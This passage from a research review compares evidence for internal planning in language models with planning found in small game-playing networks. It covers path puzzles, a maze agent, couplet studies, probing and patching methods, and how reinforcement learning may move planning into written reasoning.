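On an artificial grammar, the prompt's activations carried information about later decisions, but the amount fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. The decline was not steady on a path-finding task, in which the model read a list of linked nodes and wrote a path from start to goal. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's activations held more information about the second than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. But the second node is also easier to find because the prompt lists its link to the goal, so this result alone doesn't establish a backward search.

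Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared only their start and end nodes. When the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations still held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. Similarly, the Sokoban network can hold two routes for the same box. Researchers removed the weights through which those routes compete, and both routes survived. But the puzzle experiment measured mutual information, which can't show whether the unused path influenced the choice.

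#### How many steps a model can take without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a path a model can work out internally. Each puzzle has a hub with several branches of equal length. For example, three branches might run A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I outwards from the hub. The prompt lists the links in random order and names F as the target. The model has to answer D, the first node on the correct branch, and may write nothing else. The links near the hub don't show which branch leads to F, so the model has to trace the links between D and F.

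| Model | Greatest branch length |
|---|---|
| 1.6-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |

The criterion is generous, because a model passes a length if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Even so, a very large increase in model size added only a few steps. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so seven steps may no longer be the record.

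The limit seems to come largely from training. Models trained only on branches of length six or more never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter branches could handle lengths of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of easy and hard puzzles. A network rewarded only when every step is right may never learn the method, even if it could carry it out.

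When a model could write out its steps, it solved puzzles of length 20 after only 20 training updates. This is the clearest evidence that language models can plan much further ahead in writing than in their activations alone, at least on this kind of puzzle.

#### An agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the small-network studies on a general-purpose model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model reasons in writing and then chooses one move at a time.

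Their probes read activations from the last few tokens before the model starts reasoning, and again from the last few before it answers. A nonlinear probe recovered a rough map of the maze, with about 75% of squares correct before the reasoning and 60% after it. A linear probe did far worse. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. The model may have been following a faulty map, but two of the four directions are often correct in an open maze, so a fair amount of agreement would occur by chance.

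The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. Before the reasoning, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five all right 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, it did better on the next move (66.5%) but worse on sequences of five or more. Random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, is too easy a baseline because paths tend to run in straight lines and towards the goal. A decoder using only the rough direction of the goal would beat it easily.

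To test for a causal role, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when all layers were patched at once, at either the maze tokens or the last token before the move. Replacing the activations in every layer at the maze tokens is close to giving the model a different maze. The experiment therefore does not show whether the short decoded plans have any effect.

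### Method and storage

The methods used on the game networks have transferred well to language models, but the results need more caution there. In Sokoban, the box plan that probes could read also drove the moves. In GPT-OSS-20B, and in Llama-3.1-70B on couplets, probes could read information that the model did not seem to use at that position. A good probe result in a language model is therefore mainly useful for choosing where to intervene.

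A failed intervention doesn't prove that a plan is absent either. When researchers used a probe to edit the Sokoban network's plan for the player, they changed its move in at most 20.7% of cases. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that editing the channels directly raised this to 53.2%. For box moves, the gain was much smaller, from 82.5% to 86.3%. The network did represent a plan for the player, but the probe's direction was a poor way to change it. The same could be true of GPT-OSS-20B, where the probe is nonlinear and so even harder to turn into an edit.

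Several networks store a plan in an identifiable place. The Sokoban network stores it at squares on the board, Leela at the target squares of its later moves, and Haiku and Gemma-3-27B at the newline. In the board games, the place is part of the information, because a "down" signal at a square indicates what will happen at that square. A newline has no such connection to the end of the next line, where the planned word or sound will appear, so the features or directions active at the newline have to carry all the information about that word or sound.

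The best-understood plan in a small network and the best-supported one in a production model also differ substantially in how much they store. The Sokoban network stores a route, with a direction for each square along the way. The couplet studies found the ending stored at the newline, but they did not find the words in between stored there. In the mouse and cheese example, "rabbit" is closer to the position of the cheese than to a list of steps. Haiku's planned word does shape the words before it, but the model could use the planned ending to choose each of those words as it reaches it.

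### Is there anything like path channels in a language model?

None of the language-model studies described here found channels that hold a route step by step, or weights that extend it. The closest match is a 1.6-million-parameter transformer that Xu and colleagues trained only on their path puzzles. They measured how much of the model's attention to the listed links went to those between the target and the hub. On puzzles the model failed, this share was what it would be if attention were spread evenly across the branches, such as a quarter with four branches. The share was much higher on puzzles with three or more branches that the model solved. Its attention also followed the path in order across the layers, starting from the target.

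This resembles the backward half of plan extension, in which the Sokoban network grows a path from the target one square at a time. There is no sign of the forward half, of dead ends weakening a path, or of rival paths suppressing each other. The evidence comes from attention patterns, and no intervention has confirmed that the model depends on them.

The evidence from the large models is only behavioural. On branches longer than those in its training, Qwen 2.5-7B usually named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, and such answers made up 95% of its errors. A model that worked back from the target and stopped too early would make this mistake. That is a reasonable guess about what Qwen does, but other methods could produce the same errors.

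Architecture may prevent a language model from storing a route the way the Sokoban network does. In that network, every square receives information from all sides. In a language model, a token can use only the tokens before it, so the token for the top-left square of a text maze can't depend on the rest of the maze. A plan for the whole maze can form only at tokens that come after the maze. Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in the last few tokens of the prompt, where a few activations would have to hold the route.

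Researchers could get around this by printing the maze twice, so that each square in the second copy could draw on the complete first copy. They could then apply Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe to each square in the second copy. If each square's token encoded the direction the agent will leave that square, and editing that encoded direction changed the route, this would be strong evidence that the language model stores plans in the same form as the Sokoban network. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because training has probably done little to reward using a second copy this way.

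### Predicting behaviour

The Sokoban network plays better when it gets extra steps to compute before it moves. A comparable experiment on a language model would add filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which allow more computation without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues report evidence from multiplication that models can use filler tokens, and that pre-caching enables this. The Sokoban result would lead one to expect this kind of benefit, though multiplication isn't a planning task.

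Both kinds of network also get worse as paths get longer, but this is predictable and so is weak evidence that the mechanism transfers. A more distinctive result is that researchers could make the Sokoban network handle longer paths by strengthening the weights that maintain a path. If a similar change fixed a language model that stops partway along a branch, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism.

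The maze agent also made a mistake that resembles one by the cheese-seeking mouse, which often heads for the corner where the cheese was during training. When Arghal and colleagues placed a key in mazes that had no door, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. This mistake could have been predicted from the mouse's behaviour, but also just from the fact that networks tend to repeat what worked in training.

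### Shared circuits or separate tricks

Hanna and Ameisen noted that Gemma-2-2B's circuit for two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, is similar to Claude's. This is the best evidence that mechanisms carry over between scales.

However, this evidence supports a narrower claim than the one at issue here, because both models are transformers trained on text, and looking up a state and then its capital isn't planning. It gives some reason to expect that a planning circuit in a small language model will resemble one in a larger language model, but hardly any reason to expect that a circuit in a Sokoban-playing network will.

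A similar problem affects comparisons between Leela and Gemma-3-27B. Both use a few attention heads to carry the relevant information between positions, but attention heads carry information between positions in every transformer, so the two networks would share this feature even if they planned differently.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning in Qwen-3 is piecemeal. They think a model learns to plan on a task when it has the capacity and when the task is common, simple and important enough for reducing its training error. This is why Qwen-3 can plan when choosing an article ("a" or "an") but barely plans when writing couplets. Its planning follows a loose pattern across tasks, in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust the words before it. This second set of features differs from task to task.

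Leela provides some support for this view from outside language. Cruz found that it relies on different attention heads for different tactical patterns, so even a network that plays a single game can learn several ways of looking ahead. The Sokoban network, by contrast, seems to use one procedure everywhere, perhaps because every level has the same few kinds of move and the same weights apply at every square. Training pushes a language model much less towards a single procedure, since choosing an article and ending a couplet have little in common.

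The piecemeal view is currently the better supported of the two, but the evidence comes from models with up to 14 billion parameters, tested on a few narrow tasks. A larger model with more practice at long tasks could develop a more general planning mechanism. To test this, researchers could identify the components that carry a plan in one task, disable them, and check whether this harms planning in unrelated tasks more than disabling random components does.

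### Does reinforcement learning increase the pressure to plan?

The small networks support only part of Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models face more pressure to plan when they learn from their own outputs, as in on-policy reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network learned from the consequences of its own moves, and it plans dozens of moves ahead. But Leela also looks ahead, although it learned to match fixed targets and never had to play on from its own mistakes. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on next-token prediction looked ahead too. All three networks had a task that they could not do well without looking ahead. Both reinforcement learning and imitating the output of a search can create such a task.

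Pre-training also creates some pressure to plan. Human writers plan, so a model can predict certain words, such as "an", better if it anticipates what the writer was about to say. Wu and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary training adjusts earlier computation to help with later tokens. The advantage of reinforcement learning, if it has one, would be that it penalizes a bad early choice more heavily.

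For language models, reinforcement learning could also have the opposite effect. A model that is allowed to write before it answers can earn its reward by planning in text, which the path puzzles suggest is far easier. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model move its reasoning into the text. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 managed only one more step than the much older GPT-4o. This is weak evidence against a large effect, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the role of reinforcement learning. In the maze experiment, long sequences of moves became harder to decode after GPT-OSS-20B had written its reasoning, as one would expect if the model had done part of its planning in the text.

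*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how reinforcement learning affects planning, and notes that it has done significantly better than supervised fine-tuning. Better performance on planning tasks doesn't show whether language models plan as the small networks do, because it could come from writing out better plans.

A direct test would train two copies of the same base model, with neither allowed to write out any reasoning. One copy would write couplets and learn from a score for the finished poem. The other would learn by imitating the first copy's best couplets, so that both see similar text. Researchers would then patch the newline in each copy and check whether the words before the rhyme adapt. If they adapted more in the first copy, the difference would have to come from learning on its own outputs. A third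 copy, allowed to write notes first, would show whether the plan then moves into the text.
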